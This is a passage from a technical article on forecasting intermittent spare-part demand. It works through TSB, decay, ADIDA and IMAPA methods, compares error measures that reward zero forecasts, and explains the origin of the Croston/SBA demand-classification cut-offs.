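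| Automotive, 3,000 series | +2.6% | −2.4% | +2.2% |
| Royal Air Force, 5,000 series | +31% | +12% | +14% |

The squared errors of the three methods differed by less than 1% in both collections, as the calculation for the spare part suggests. But a bias of 31% is about three times what the formula predicts for Croston's method on the air force parts, and SBA's forecasts should have been slightly too low. Babai and colleagues suggest that demand for these parts was not stationary. All three methods update the forecast only when demand occurs, so the forecast doesn't fall if a part goes out of use.

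## What do TSB, ADIDA and IMAPA change?

If the machines that use the spare part were scrapped after month 12, Croston's forecast would still be 1.11 ten years later and SBA's would still be 1.00, because neither method updates its forecast in periods without demand. TSB solves this by updating part of the forecast in every period. ADIDA and IMAPA add up demand over longer periods before forecasting it, so fewer observations are zero.

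### TSB

Slow-moving items often become obsolete without anyone noticing. In *Intermittent demand*, Teunter, Syntetos and Babai (2011) cite a petrochemical company where 54% of stocked parts had seen no demand for five years, and the US Department of Defense, which held $1.5 billion worth of parts with no demand. Poor forecasts are only one cause of dead stock, but a firm with thousands of slow-moving items can hardly review each one by hand.

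Their method, named TSB after their initials, replaces the inter-demand interval with the demand probability π. At the end of each period:

1. Update the probability, whether or not there was a demand: new π = β d + (1 − β) × old π, where d is 1 if there was a demand and 0 if there was none.
2. If there was a demand, also update the size z with constant α, as in Croston's method.
3. Forecast πz units for every future period.

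TSB differs from Croston's method in more than notation, even though π is 1/p. A month without demand counts as an observation of the probability, whereas an interval can't be observed until the next demand ends it.

With both constants at 0.2, and starting from π = 1/3 and z = 3 after month 3, the spare part's forecasts are:

| Month | Demand | π | z | TSB forecast πz | Croston forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
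| 3 | 3 | 0.333 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.267 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.213 | 3.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.171 | 3.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.337 | 3.40 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.269 | 3.40 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.415 | 3.12 | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.332 | 3.12 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.266 | 3.12 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.413 | 3.296 | 1.36 | 1.11 |

TSB's size estimates are the same as Croston's. Its forecast falls by 20% in each month without demand, so six more such months would lower it from 1.36 to 0.36, while Croston's forecast would stay at 1.11.

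TSB also avoids Croston's bias, because it multiplies its two estimates instead of dividing one by the other. If demand sizes do not depend on when demands occur, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, which is the true mean demand μπ. Teunter and colleagues describe the method as unbiased at an arbitrary point in time, but it is biased just after a demand. The newest observation of the probability is then always 1, so the expected estimate is β + (1 − β)π and the forecast is too high by 100β(p − 1) per cent. With β = 0.2, the forecast for the spare part is 40% too high, which is the same error in exponential smoothing that led Croston to design a new method.

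A smaller β reduces this error and also makes the forecast steadier. Because the two estimates are independent, the variance of the TSB forecast is

Var(πz) = [β/(2 − β) × π(1 − π) + π²] × [α/(2 − α) × σ² + μ²] − π²μ²

For the spare part, with α = 0.2, the methods compare as follows:

| | Average bias, all months | Average bias just after a demand | Standard deviation of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
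| Exponential smoothing | 0% | +40% | 0.59 |
| Croston | +7% | +7% | 0.34 |
| TSB, β = 0.2 | 0% | +40% | 0.57 |
| TSB, β = 0.02 | 0% | +4% | 0.21 |

When its two smoothing constants are equal, TSB behaves much like exponential smoothing. Teunter and colleagues acknowledge that exponential smoothing and moving averages, like TSB, are unbiased over all periods and fall when demand stops. They prefer to keep π and z separate partly because stock rules that use both have performed considerably better than rules based on mean demand alone.

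Kourentzes reports their advice to give the probability a smaller constant than the size. One reason is that the probability is updated more often. An item with an average interval of three months gets about three updates of π for each update of z, so a β of 0.07 discounts old evidence as fast as an α of 0.2. For an item that sells in one month out of ten, the matching β is about 0.02. Another reason is that β limits how much history the estimate can use. *When Does Pooling Pay?* (Bai and Chu, 2025) gives a bound for exponential discounting, by which a constant of 0.2 retains the equivalent of at most five periods of evidence, and one of 0.02 retains at most 50. With only five months of evidence, a planner can learn very little about whether an item sells once in five months or once in ten.

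A small β makes the forecast respond slowly to obsolescence. With β = 0.02, the spare part's forecast after month 12 is 1.10, and six further empty months lower it only to 0.98. It takes about 34 empty months to halve, compared with three at β = 0.2. How quickly the forecast should fall depends on how unlikely the gap would be if the item were still in use. For the spare part, the chance of six empty months in a row would be 9%. For an item that sells in one month out of ten, it would be 53%, so a β of 0.2 would often cut the forecast by three quarters when demand had not changed.

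### Hyperbolic and linear decay

Some firms deal with obsolescence by adding a rule of their own. Prestwich, Tarim and colleagues (2014), in *Intermittency and Obsolescence*, know of an inventory company that forces Croston's forecasts to zero after a set number of empty periods. They compare TSB with two methods that keep Croston's interval estimate but reduce the forecast while the current interval runs on. If q is the number of empty periods since the last demand, the forecasts are:

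- hyperbolic decay: z / (p + βq/2)
- linear decay: (z/p) × (1 − βq/(2p)), or zero once this becomes negative

Both methods return to Croston's z/p at each demand. The factor of one half makes the reductions offset Croston's bias. With random demand, the average number of empty periods since the last demand is p − 1, so linear decay lowers the forecast by a fraction of about β(p − 1)/(2p) on average. For the spare part, at β = 0.2, the reduction is 6.7% and Croston's bias is 7.4%. Unlike SBA, these methods do not change the forecast for an item that sells in every period. Just after a demand, however, they have the same upward bias as Croston's method.

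If demand for the spare part stopped after month 12, the forecasts would fall like this:

| Empty months | TSB, β = 0.2 | TSB, β = 0.02 | Hyperbolic, β = 0.2 | Linear, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 24 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 36 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0 |

Only the linear forecast reaches exactly zero, in the thirtieth empty month. A part still in use would almost never have a gap that long by chance. For an item with an average interval of ten months between demands, the same rule would take about 100 months to reach zero, which is a long time to keep stocking an obsolete part.

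Prestwich and colleagues also add up all the forecasts made after demand stops. The total is f/β for TSB and roughly fp/β for linear decay, where f is the forecast when demand stops. Under hyperbolic decay, the total grows without limit. For the spare part, it is 6.8 units for TSB with β = 0.2, about 17 for linear decay and 55 for TSB with β = 0.02. Whether TSB or linear decay does better therefore depends on how much smaller a constant the planner chooses for TSB.

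They nevertheless rank linear decay first, largely because it is the most accurate method in every period after its forecast reaches zero. This ranking relies heavily on distant periods, by which time a planner would probably have removed the part from stock. Their comparison of squared errors also seems to contain a mistake. They give TSB's total as f²/β², but the squares of a forecast that falls by a proportion β each period add up to f²/(β(2 − β)). For the spare part, linear decay's total is about 10f². At β = 0.02, the correction lowers TSB's total from 2,500f² to about 25f², which is still higher than linear decay's. At β = 0.2, it lowers TSB's total from 25f² to about 2.8f², which puts TSB ahead.

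Their simulations, which follow the design of Teunter and colleagues, are less one-sided. Demand initially occurred in 20% or 50% of periods. Each method ran with several smoothing constants, and the comparison used the best. When the demand probability declined steadily to zero, TSB had the lowest errors on all three measures, although every method forecast too much because none allows for a trend. When demand stopped suddenly, linear decay had the lowest mean error and mean absolute error, and TSB had the lowest root mean squared error. A firm has to choose its constants before seeing the outcome, so a planner shouldn't expect a method to do as well as it did here.

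### ADIDA

The aggregate-disaggregate intermittent demand approach, or ADIDA, leaves the forecasting method open and changes the data it works on. Nikolopoulos, Syntetos and colleagues (2010), in *An aggregate-disaggregate intermittent demand approach (ADIDA) to forecasting*, proposed it and tried it on the 5,000 Royal Air Force series. Spithourakis, Petropoulos and colleagues, in *A systemic view of the ADIDA framework*, set out the steps:

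1. Choose a bucket length of A periods.
2. Counting back from the latest period, add up the demand in each bucket. Discard any periods left over at the start.
3. Forecast the total for the next bucket.
4. Divide that forecast among the periods of the bucket.

Grouping the spare part's year of demand into three-month buckets gives four totals: 3, 0, 7 and 4. Exponential smoothing with α = 0.2, started at the first total, moves from 3 to 2.4, then 3.32, then 3.456. Dividing the last value by three gives a forecast of 1.15 units a month.

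The last step usually splits a bucket's forecast equally among its months. Nikolopoulos and colleagues also tried splitting it by each month's share of demand in the latest bucket, or by each month's average share across all buckets. All the demand in the spare part's latest bucket came in the third month, so the first alternative would forecast 0, 0 and 3.46 for the next three months. Equal shares gave the most accurate forecasts for the air force parts, as one would expect if demand is equally likely in every month of a bucket.

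**Zeros and variance.** If demand is equally likely in every period, the expected share of empty buckets is (1 − π)ᴬ. For the spare part, three-month buckets reduce this share from 67% to 30%, and in the actual record one bucket out of four is empty. In *Another look at estimators for intermittent demand*, Petropoulos, Kourentzes and Nikolopoulos suggest that a bucket as long as the mean inter-demand interval will remove almost all the zeros. This is true if demand arrives fairly regularly. If it arrives at random, about a third of such buckets are still empty, and the bucket must be two or three times the mean interval to bring that share below 5%.

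Aggregation makes the intervals between demands less variable, and if no bucket is empty, there are no intervals left to forecast. The variation moves into the demand sizes. The non-zero totals of 3, 7 and 4 have a CV² of 0.13, compared with 0.10 for the monthly sizes, because the third bucket combines two orders. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that Croston's method can also be seen as aggregation, with buckets of varying length that each end at a demand. This removes every zero, but the planner must also forecast the length of the next bucket. They also propose the reverse of ADIDA, in which each bucket holds a fixed quantity, such as a pallet, and the planner forecasts how long customers will take to use it up.

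Spithourakis and colleagues show that averaging over A periods divides the standard deviation of random noise by √A. For the spare part, three-month buckets reduce the standard deviation of the exponential smoothing forecast from 0.59 to 0.34 units. The average error just after a demand falls from 40% to 13%, because the bucket containing the latest demand also covers two other months.

Much of this improvement comes from smoothing more slowly. An α of 0.2 per quarter discounts old data at about the same rate as an α of 0.07 per month. Ordinary monthly smoothing with α = 0.07, started at 1 after month 3, gives a final forecast of 1.16, almost the same as ADIDA's 1.15. So when a study finds that ADIDA beats exponential smoothing with the same constant, a smaller constant might have done as well.

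**Aggregation loses information.** Twelve months of data become four observations, which may be too few to estimate a forecasting method with several parameters. The buckets also hide when a demand occurred. An order in the first month of a bucket has the same effect as one in the third, although the later order is more recent. If the record's length is not a multiple of A, the oldest data go unused. Five-month buckets would drop the spare part's first two months and leave only two totals.

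Forecasts made with long buckets also react late to change. In the simulations by Spithourakis and colleagues, the forecasts lagged a steady trend, and the error grew rapidly with bucket length. When demand followed a twelve-month cycle, six-month buckets delayed the forecast so much that it was high when demand was low. Spithourakis and colleagues recommend removing any seasonal pattern before aggregating and restoring it afterwards.

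Nikolopoulos and colleagues examined a bucket length that suits stock control, the lead time plus the review period. For the spare part, with a lead time of two months and a monthly review, that is three months. The planner can then skip the last step and use the bucket forecast of 3.46 units as the estimate of mean demand over the protection period. The order-up-to level of 8 cannot be derived from this forecast alone, because it is only a mean.

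Another approach is to test several bucket lengths on the history and keep the one with the lowest squared error or the best value of an information criterion, which penalises complicated models. On the air force parts, the most accurate length was eight or nine months, depending on the forecasting method, but Nikolopoulos and colleagues identified it in hindsight and did not show that it would suit other items. The choice can matter a lot on a short record. With the same α and starting method, the forecasts for the spare part are 1.00, 1.15, 0.98 and 0.77 using buckets of two, three, four and six months respectively.

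### IMAPA

The intermittent multiple aggregation prediction algorithm (IMAPA) avoids choosing a single bucket length by averaging the forecasts from several. It adapts an earlier method for fast-moving goods, which combines separate estimates of level, trend and season. Intermittent series rarely show a clear trend or season, so *Forecast Combinations for Intermittent Demand* (Petropoulos and Kourentzes, 2015) instead converts each forecast to demand per month and averages them with equal weights.

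For the spare part, exponential smoothing with α = 0.2, started at the first bucket each time, gives:

| Bucket length | Totals | Forecast per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 2, 0, 0, 4 | 1.41 |
| 2 months | 0, 3, 0, 5, 2, 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 months | 3, 0, 7, 4 | 1.15 |
| **Average** | | **1.19** |

The monthly figure is 1.41 rather than the 1.47 given earlier for exponential smoothing because smoothing now starts at month 1's demand of zero. Starting values affect the two-month buckets even more, because the first bucket is empty and still has a weight of 33% in the final forecast. If smoothing started at the average bucket instead, the three forecasts would be 1.51, 1.39 and 1.24, and IMAPA's would be 1.38.

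Petropoulos and Kourentzes used every bucket length from one to twelve months on air force series with 72 months of history. They tried several forecasters and recommend choosing one for each bucket length according to the ADI and CV² of the bucket totals. If no bucket is empty, the forecaster is exponential smoothing with a constant fitted to the data. Otherwise, it is Croston's method if CV² is at most 2 − 1.5 × ADI, and SBA if CV² is higher. Croston's method and SBA both use smoothing constants fixed at 0.1.

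At the monthly level, all 3,810 series in the test used SBA. With twelve-month buckets, 2,078 still used SBA, 105 used Croston's method and 1,627 used exponential smoothing, so more than half of the series still had some zeros in their annual totals. The test also excluded almost a quarter of the collection because those parts had fewer than four non-zero buckets at one or more bucket lengths, although they are the parts where aggregation has the least to work with.

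Software differs on this point. The R package tsintermittent follows the original approach and selects among Croston's method, SBA and exponential smoothing. It skips any bucket length that leaves fewer than four observations, so a twelve-month record allows buckets of at most three months. Nixtla's Python library statsforecast uses exponential smoothing with a fitted constant at every length. Its version of ADIDA also uses exponential smoothing, whereas Nikolopoulos and colleagues tested ADIDA with SBA and the naive forecast.

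The choice can change the result noticeably. Under the original rules, the spare part would get SBA at all three bucket lengths. With α = 0.2, and starting from the first demand and first interval at each length, the forecasts would be 1.00, 0.90 and 0.99, which average 0.97 instead of 1.19. Anyone comparing published results for "IMAPA" needs to check which version the researchers ran.

Petropoulos and Kourentzes found little benefit in averaging forecasts from different methods applied to the same monthly data. They explain that such forecasts tend to be close together and to miss in the same direction. All are too high in a month without demand, and usually all are too low in a month with demand. Averaging two forecasts that are both too high gives an error halfway between theirs, so the errors don't cancel. Petropoulos and Kourentzes argue that forecasts made with different bucket lengths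 differ enough for averaging to help.

This argument barely applies to the spare part. The three forecasts range from 1.00 to 1.41, and monthly demand was always either zero or at least 2, so all three would have missed in the same direction in every month of the record. The absolute error of their average would therefore equal the average of their absolute errors. The more convincing benefit is that IMAPA performed about as well as ADIDA with a bucket length chosen in hindsight, without requiring anyone to choose a length.

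IMAPA's equal weights may be less suitable for an item in decline. In *Intermittent demand, inventory obsolescence, and temporal aggregation forecasts*, Sanguri, Patra and colleagues (2023) show one series whose monthly values have no obvious trend but whose totals over longer buckets clearly fall, and another with no trend at any bucket length. Because IMAPA would weight the bucket lengths identically in both cases, they propose estimating the weights from each item's history, and their tests support this for items at risk of obsolescence. The estimation requires enough history to tell a real decline from a run of months without demand.

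### Five forecasts for one part

The table below gives each method's forecast for the spare part after month 12, and again after six more months without demand. All smoothing constants are 0.2. ADIDA and IMAPA both use exponential smoothing, ADIDA with three-month buckets and IMAPA with buckets of one, two and three months.

| Method | Forecast after month 12 | After six further empty months |
|---|---|---|
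| Croston | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SBA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TSB | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| ADIDA | 1.15 | 0.74 |
| IMAPA | 1.19 | 0.54 |

The ADIDA and IMAPA forecasts fall here because exponential smoothing treats an empty bucket as an observation of zero. If ADIDA applied SBA to the bucket totals instead, its forecast would not change over the same six months.

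## What do the usual error measures reward when most periods are zero?

The five forecasts for the spare part range from 1.00 to 1.36 units a month. To find out which method works best, a planner would normally compare each method's past forecasts with the demand that followed. The result can be reversed by the choice among the usual error measures, because some are lowest when the forecast is the mean and others when it is the median, which is zero for the spare part.

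### Absolute and squared error

Raising a forecast by a small amount increases the absolute error by that amount in every month when demand is at or below the forecast, and reduces it by that amount in every month when demand is higher. The change lowers the mean absolute error (MAE) only while more than half of the months have higher demand, so the median has the lowest MAE. The newsvendor calculation gives the same result if a shortage costs as much as a leftover.

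For the spare part, the constant forecast with the lowest MAE is therefore zero, with an error of 1.17. Each unit added to the forecast raises the error by a third of a unit, up to a forecast of 2, the size of the smallest order. If a planner tested the five forecasts on these twelve months, MAE would rank them from smallest to largest, with SBA's 1.00 first and TSB's 1.36 last. As *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting* notes, zero has the lowest average absolute error whenever at least half of the periods are zero, however large the other values are.

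The expected squared error of a forecast f is

E(D − f)² = Var(D) + (mean demand − f)²

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when f equals the mean. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* points out that the two measures have the same best forecast only if the predictive distribution is symmetric. For intermittent demand, that distribution is far from symmetric.

If an item has a demand probability of 0.3 per period and a demand size of 1 + Poisson(4), its mean size is 5 and its mean demand is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units per period. A forecast of zero is exactly right in 70% of periods and misses by 5 on average in the rest, so its mean absolute error (MAE) is 1.50. A forecast of 1.5, the true mean, has a higher MAE of 2.11, because it misses by 1.5 in 70% of periods and by about 3.52 on average in the rest.

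The order reverses under root mean squared error. The mean squared demand is 0.3 × (5² + 4) = 8.7, so the error is √8.7 = 2.95 for the zero forecast and √(8.7 − 1.5²) = 2.54 for the true mean.

The zero forecast is a correct estimate of the median, but it is useless for most planning. If a firm stocks 100 such items and adds up their median forecasts, it will plan for no demand when it should expect 150 units per period.

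A drawback of squared error is its sensitivity to rare large orders. If a customer ordered 20 of the spare part in one month, a forecast of 1.17 would have a squared error of 355 in that month, more than nine times its total over the original twelve months.

### Percentage errors

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by actual demand, so it is undefined whenever demand is zero. If those periods are left out, MAPE measures error only when there is demand. In the spare part's four months with demand, the constant forecast with the lowest MAPE is 3, more than two and a half times mean demand over all months.

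Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) instead divides the error by the average of forecast and demand. When demand is zero, every positive forecast scores 200%, whether it is 1 or 10, as Deep and Shallow's *forecast error measures intermittent demand* (2020) notes. A forecast of exactly zero usually counts as perfect then. For the item above, always forecasting zero therefore gives an average sMAPE of 60%, while always forecasting 0.01 gives almost 200%.

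Other variants avoid some of these problems:

- The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) divides the sum of the absolute errors by total demand. It is undefined only if the whole test period has no demand, though *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that this is not so rare in short tests. For the spare part, it would happen in 30% of three-month tests. On a single series WAPE ranks forecasts exactly as MAE does, and the zero forecast always scores 100%.
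- Relative errors divide by the naive forecast's error in the same period. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) observes that this error is often zero for intermittent demand, since one empty period frequently follows another.
- The mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE) converts each percentage error to an angle, which cannot exceed 1.57. Deep and Shallow recommends it, but it can favour zero even more strongly than MAE does. For the item above, the zero forecast scores 0.24 if a correct forecast of zero counts as no error, while every positive forecast scores at least 1.10.

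### MASE and RMSSE

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) to avoid dividing by individual demands. One of their test series was the monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, which included zeros. For a series without a seasonal pattern, the definition is

MASE = mean of |yₜ − ŷₜ| over the test periods / mean of |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| over the history

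The denominator is the error that the naive forecast would have made on the history, so a planner can average MASE over bolts and engines. It is zero only if demand never changed, as in a history with no sales at all. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) uses squares instead:

RMSSE = √( mean of (yₜ − ŷₜ)² over the test periods / mean of (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² over the history )

Scaling an error measure doesn't change which forecast scores best on a series. For the item above, with a long history, the naive forecast has a mean absolute error of 2.30 and a root mean squared error of 3.59. MASE therefore still favours the zero forecast (0.65, against 0.92 for the true mean), while RMSSE favours the true mean (0.71, against 0.82 for the zero forecast). According to *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022), Kolassa argued in 2016 that MASE, like MAE, is unsuitable for intermittent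 demand. The M5 competition, which used the daily Walmart series, scored its point forecasts by RMSSE.

The same problem occurs with real data. SAS's *The objectives of forecasting* (2012) describes a comparison by Teunter on 5,000 intermittent items, in which forecasting zero in every period gave a lower error than exponential smoothing, a moving average, bootstrapping and three versions of Croston's method. *Deep and Shallow* tested a zero forecast on 3,671 daily series from the UCI online shop data. The zero forecast ranked first on MASE and five other measures, ahead of Croston's method, exponential smoothing and ARIMA (a standard family of statistical models), but last on measures of bias.

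### A simulation with an all-zero forecast

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, simulated the item described above. They generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 periods) and forecast the next twelve periods. They were mainly interested in TimesFM-3, a foundation model that Google released in August 2026. A foundation model is a large neural network trained on many series so that users can apply it to new ones without further training. TimesFM-3 predicts the nine deciles (the 0.1 to 0.9 quantiles) and uses the median as its point forecast.

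The table gives the range of average results over the four lengths. Mean error is forecast minus demand, divided by the same denominator as MASE.

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 | −0.72 to −0.67 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 | −0.67 to −0.57 |
| Four other foundation models | 0.678–0.786 | 0.758–0.808 | −0.67 to −0.54 |
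| TimesFM-3, deciles averaged | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
| Croston | 0.935–1.042 | 0.696–0.769 | |
| SBA | 0.921–1.025 | 0.694–0.763 | −0.04 to +0.05 |
| TSB | 0.916–0.971 | 0.716–0.764 | −0.10 to 0.00 |
| ADIDA | 0.926–0.972 | 0.700–0.753 | −0.09 to −0.02 |
| IMAPA | 0.923–0.972 | 0.701–0.757 | |
| Mean of the history | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

TimesFM-3 had a lower MASE than every method in the Croston family at every length, and all the differences were statistically significant. But the all-zero forecast had the lowest MASE at every length, and the mean errors show that TimesFM-3's median was not much above zero. TimesFM-3 did worse than the Croston family on RMSSE.

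Replacing the median with the average of the nine deciles removed the gap. The model's estimate of the distribution stayed the same, so its poor RMSSE came from the choice of point forecast, not from a worse estimate of the distribution. The average of the nine deciles isn't always so close to the mean, because it leaves out the extremes of the distribution. For this item, the exact deciles average 1.11, while the true mean is 1.5. TimesFM-3's estimated deciles happened to average much closer to 1.5.

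sMAPE gave a third ranking. The naive forecast had the lowest value (84% to 87%) because it often repeats a zero exactly, while TimesFM-3 had the highest (192% to 199%) because its forecasts were close to zero but not equal to it.

SBA had a lower MASE than Croston's method at every length, but SBA always reduces Croston's forecast by a fixed percentage, and for this item almost any reduction lowers the absolute error. Its RMSSE was less than 1% lower. No method had a lower RMSSE than the plain average of the history at any length, which is unsurprising for an item whose demand pattern never changes.

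Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the test with demand probabilities from 0.1 to 0.6 and a range of average demand sizes. In some versions they added outliers or made the sizes more variable. In every version, the best of SBA, TSB and ADIDA had a lower RMSSE than TimesFM-3's median forecast at every length. TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA on MASE shrank as demand became more frequent, as one would expect, because the median then moves away from zero.

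### Signed error and periods in stock

The mean error in the table is signed, so positive and negative errors cancel. It shows that the zero forecast is biased, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since a forecast that is 10 too high one month and 10 too low the next has a mean error of zero. It also doesn't reflect when the errors occur. Wallström's thesis, *Evaluation of forecasting techniques and forecast errors with focus on intermittent demand*, found that the accumulated signed error could suggest an unbiased forecast when other measures showed a bias.

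Wallström and Segerstedt (2010), in *Evaluation of forecasting error measurements and techniques for intermittent demand*, proposed periods in stock (PIS) to take timing into account. The measure treats each forecast as a delivery to an imaginary stock, from which customers draw. At the end of every period, it adds up the units left over, or subtracts the units owed:

PIS = sum over all periods i of (total forecast up to i − total demand up to i)

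If the forecast is one unit a day for three days and nobody orders anything, the stock is 1, then 2, then 3, so PIS is +6. A large negative value means lasting shortages. In the simulation by Ebrahim and colleagues, PIS over twelve periods, divided by mean demand, was −91 to −81 for the zero forecast, −81 to −74 for TimesFM-3's median, and −7 to +2 for SBA.

On a short record, PIS also depends on the order in which demands arrive. The errors of a constant 1.17 forecast for the spare part cancel over the year, but its PIS is +19 because most of the demand came late. If the months were reversed, its PIS would be −19. The zero forecast scores −72 and −110 in these two cases, so PIS still shows that it is far too low. PIS would be much less reliable for choosing between Croston's 1.11 and SBA's 1.00.

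Wallström and Segerstedt also proposed counting the periods in which the imaginary stock is short. They concluded that no single measure captures every aspect of forecast error and that planners need several.

### Choosing smoothing constants

Planning software can also use an error measure to choose α and β, by searching for the values that would have given the lowest error on an item's history. Kourentzes compared five measures for this purpose on the 3,000 automotive series. Three were mean squared error, MAE and the absolute value of PIS. The other two were new and compare each forecast with average demand up to that point, instead of with the latest demand:

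rate error in period i = forecast for i − average demand over periods 1 to i

The mean absolute rate error (MAR) sums the absolute values of these errors, and the mean squared rate error (MSR) sums their squares.

Fitting with MAR or MSR mostly gave low constants, in line with the usual advice. Squared error and MAE often gave much higher ones, and PIS gave the highest. Kourentzes then ranked the resulting forecasts by their PIS on later months. The average ranks, where lower is better, were 2.86 for MAR, 2.87 for MSR, 3.01 for squared error, 3.04 for MAE and 3.22 for PIS. Constants fitted with PIS therefore did worst even when the forecasts were judged by PIS. In stock simulations, the constants from MAR and MSR gave better service with less stock than those from squared error or MAE.

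Kourentzes argues that comparing a demand rate with individual demands is not meaningful because they are different kinds of quantity. That goes too far for squared error, which is minimized by the mean, but squared error is noisy. For the spare part, fluctuations in Croston's forecast at α = 0.2 add only about 4% to the squared error, which is too small an effect to detect reliably in a record of two years or less. The smoothing constant with the lowest error may just happen to fit a few large orders.

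The rate measures reduce noise by averaging past demand, but the averaging also favours stable forecasts. If demand for the spare part stopped after month 12, its average over two years would be 0.58 units a month, and a correct forecast of zero would score as 0.58 too low under MAR. The test is also limited because the automotive parts sold in at least about half of their months. Their medians were therefore usually not zero, and the results are a poor guide to which constants would give the lowest MAE for items that sell once or twice a year.

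## Which method is most accurate for which kind of demand?

The four demand classes were meant to help planners choose a forecasting method. Older schemes also sorted items by how often and how unevenly they sold, but their cut-offs were a matter of judgement. Williams left them to managers in 1984, and Eaves fitted a later set to Royal Air Force parts in 2002. In *On the categorization of demand patterns*, Syntetos, Boylan and Croston instead calculated where each method should have the lowest error and drew the classes around those regions. Johnston and Boylan had already used simulation to find one such boundary in 1996, showing that Croston's method beat exponential smoothing once the average interval between demands exceeded 1.25 periods.

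### Where 1.32 and 0.49 come from

The cut-offs come from comparing the expected squared errors of Croston's method and SBA, which differ only because the forecasts differ in variance and bias. SBA multiplies Croston's forecast by 1 − α/2, which lowers the variance by a fraction α − α²/4. SBA has the lower expected squared error if this reduction in variance exceeds any increase in squared bias.

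Two extreme cases give the two cut-offs. Suppose first that an item sells in every period, so that p = 1 and only the sizes vary. Croston's forecast then has no bias and a variance of σ² α/(2 − α), while SBA's forecast is too low by μα/2. SBA wins if

(α − α²/4) × σ² α/(2 − α) > μ²α²/4

which simplifies to CV² > (2 − α)/(4 − α). The right-hand side is 0.49 for α = 0.05 or 0.1, and 0.48 for α = 0.15.

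Now suppose that every demand has the same size and only the intervals vary. For small α, the condition becomes

2p(p − 1) > 1 − (p − 1)²

or p > 4/3. At α = 0.15, the full formula gives 1.32.

For items between these extremes, the small-α condition is

CV² > 2/p − 3/2

The smoothing constant α cancels out, which explains why the cut-offs barely change over its realistic range. The boundary runs from a CV² of 0.5 at p = 1 down to zero at p = 4/3. SBA is always more accurate for an item above either cut-off. Below both cut-offs, either method can be more accurate. Syntetos and colleagues assigned this whole region, the smooth class, to Croston's method because it did better in most of their calculations and the differences were otherwise very small. An item with an ADI of 1.2 and a CV² of 0.3 is therefore classed as smooth and assigned to Croston's method, although SBA is more accurate for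 it according to the formula.

The scheme recommends SBA for the other three classes, so the border between intermittent and lumpy items does not affect the choice between these two methods, and the CV² cut-off matters only for items that sell in at least three periods out of four.

### Kostenko and Hyndman's boundary

In 2006 Kostenko and Hyndman proposed replacing the rectangular corner with a sloping line. As Kourentzes gives the rule, a planner should use SBA if

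CV² > 2 − 1.5 × ADI

and Croston's method otherwise. This line joins the two ends of the small-α curve and is never more than 0.04 above it. In their reply, Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2006), in *Viewpoint*, welcomed the criticism as constructive.

Of the 3,000 automotive series, 1,271 are smooth and would get Croston's method under the original scheme. Only 616 would get it under the new rule, so about half of the smooth items switch to SBA.

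*Forecasting-based SKU classification* (Heinecke, Syntetos and Wang, 2011) tested the two schemes on more than 10,000 items from three industries. According to Petropoulos and Kourentzes, the scheme with the sloping line gave more accurate forecasts overall, although the original scheme is simpler to apply. The schemes can't differ on slow-moving items, because both recommend SBA whenever ADI exceeds 4/3.

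### How much accuracy is at stake

The formulas also show how large the differences should be. The table takes one hypothetical item from each class and gives the expected squared error one period ahead, relative to Croston's method with α = 0.2:

| Demand class | ADI | CV² | SBA | Exponential smoothing, α = 0.2 | Exponential smoothing, α = 0.2/ADI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1.1 | 0.1 | +1.8% | +0.8% | −0.2% |
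| Erratic | 1.1 | 1.0 | −1.1% | +0.8% | −0.2% |
| Intermittent | 5 | 0.1 | −0.6% | +8.5% | −0.4% |
| Lumpy | 5 | 1.0 | −0.5% | +8.5% | −0.4% |

SBA does better in the three classes where it should, but by about 1% or less. Exponential smoothing seems to do far worse on slow-moving items, mostly because of its smoothing constant. It updates in every period, as TSB does, so for an item with an ADI of 5 it discounts old data five times as fast as Croston's method with the same α. Dividing its constant by the ADI makes exponential smoothing slightly more accurate than Croston's method in all four classes.

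Syntetos and colleagues used the same smoothing constant for every method. They acknowledged that this could put some methods at a disadvantage but did not investigate further. They concluded, to their surprise, that Croston's method should always beat exponential smoothing, but this conclusion depends on using the same constant.

### Automotive parts

Syntetos and colleagues tested their rules on the 3,000 automotive series, using 13 months to set starting values and the remaining 11 to measure errors. For each series, they checked whether the method their rules named had the lowest squared error. The rules did better than chance, both for each pair of methods and for all three together. Croston's method beat exponential smoothing even on the smoother items, a surprising result that Syntetos and colleagues tentatively attributed to the high variability of exponential smoothing's errors.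 The test does not measure how much accuracy a planner would gain by following the rules.

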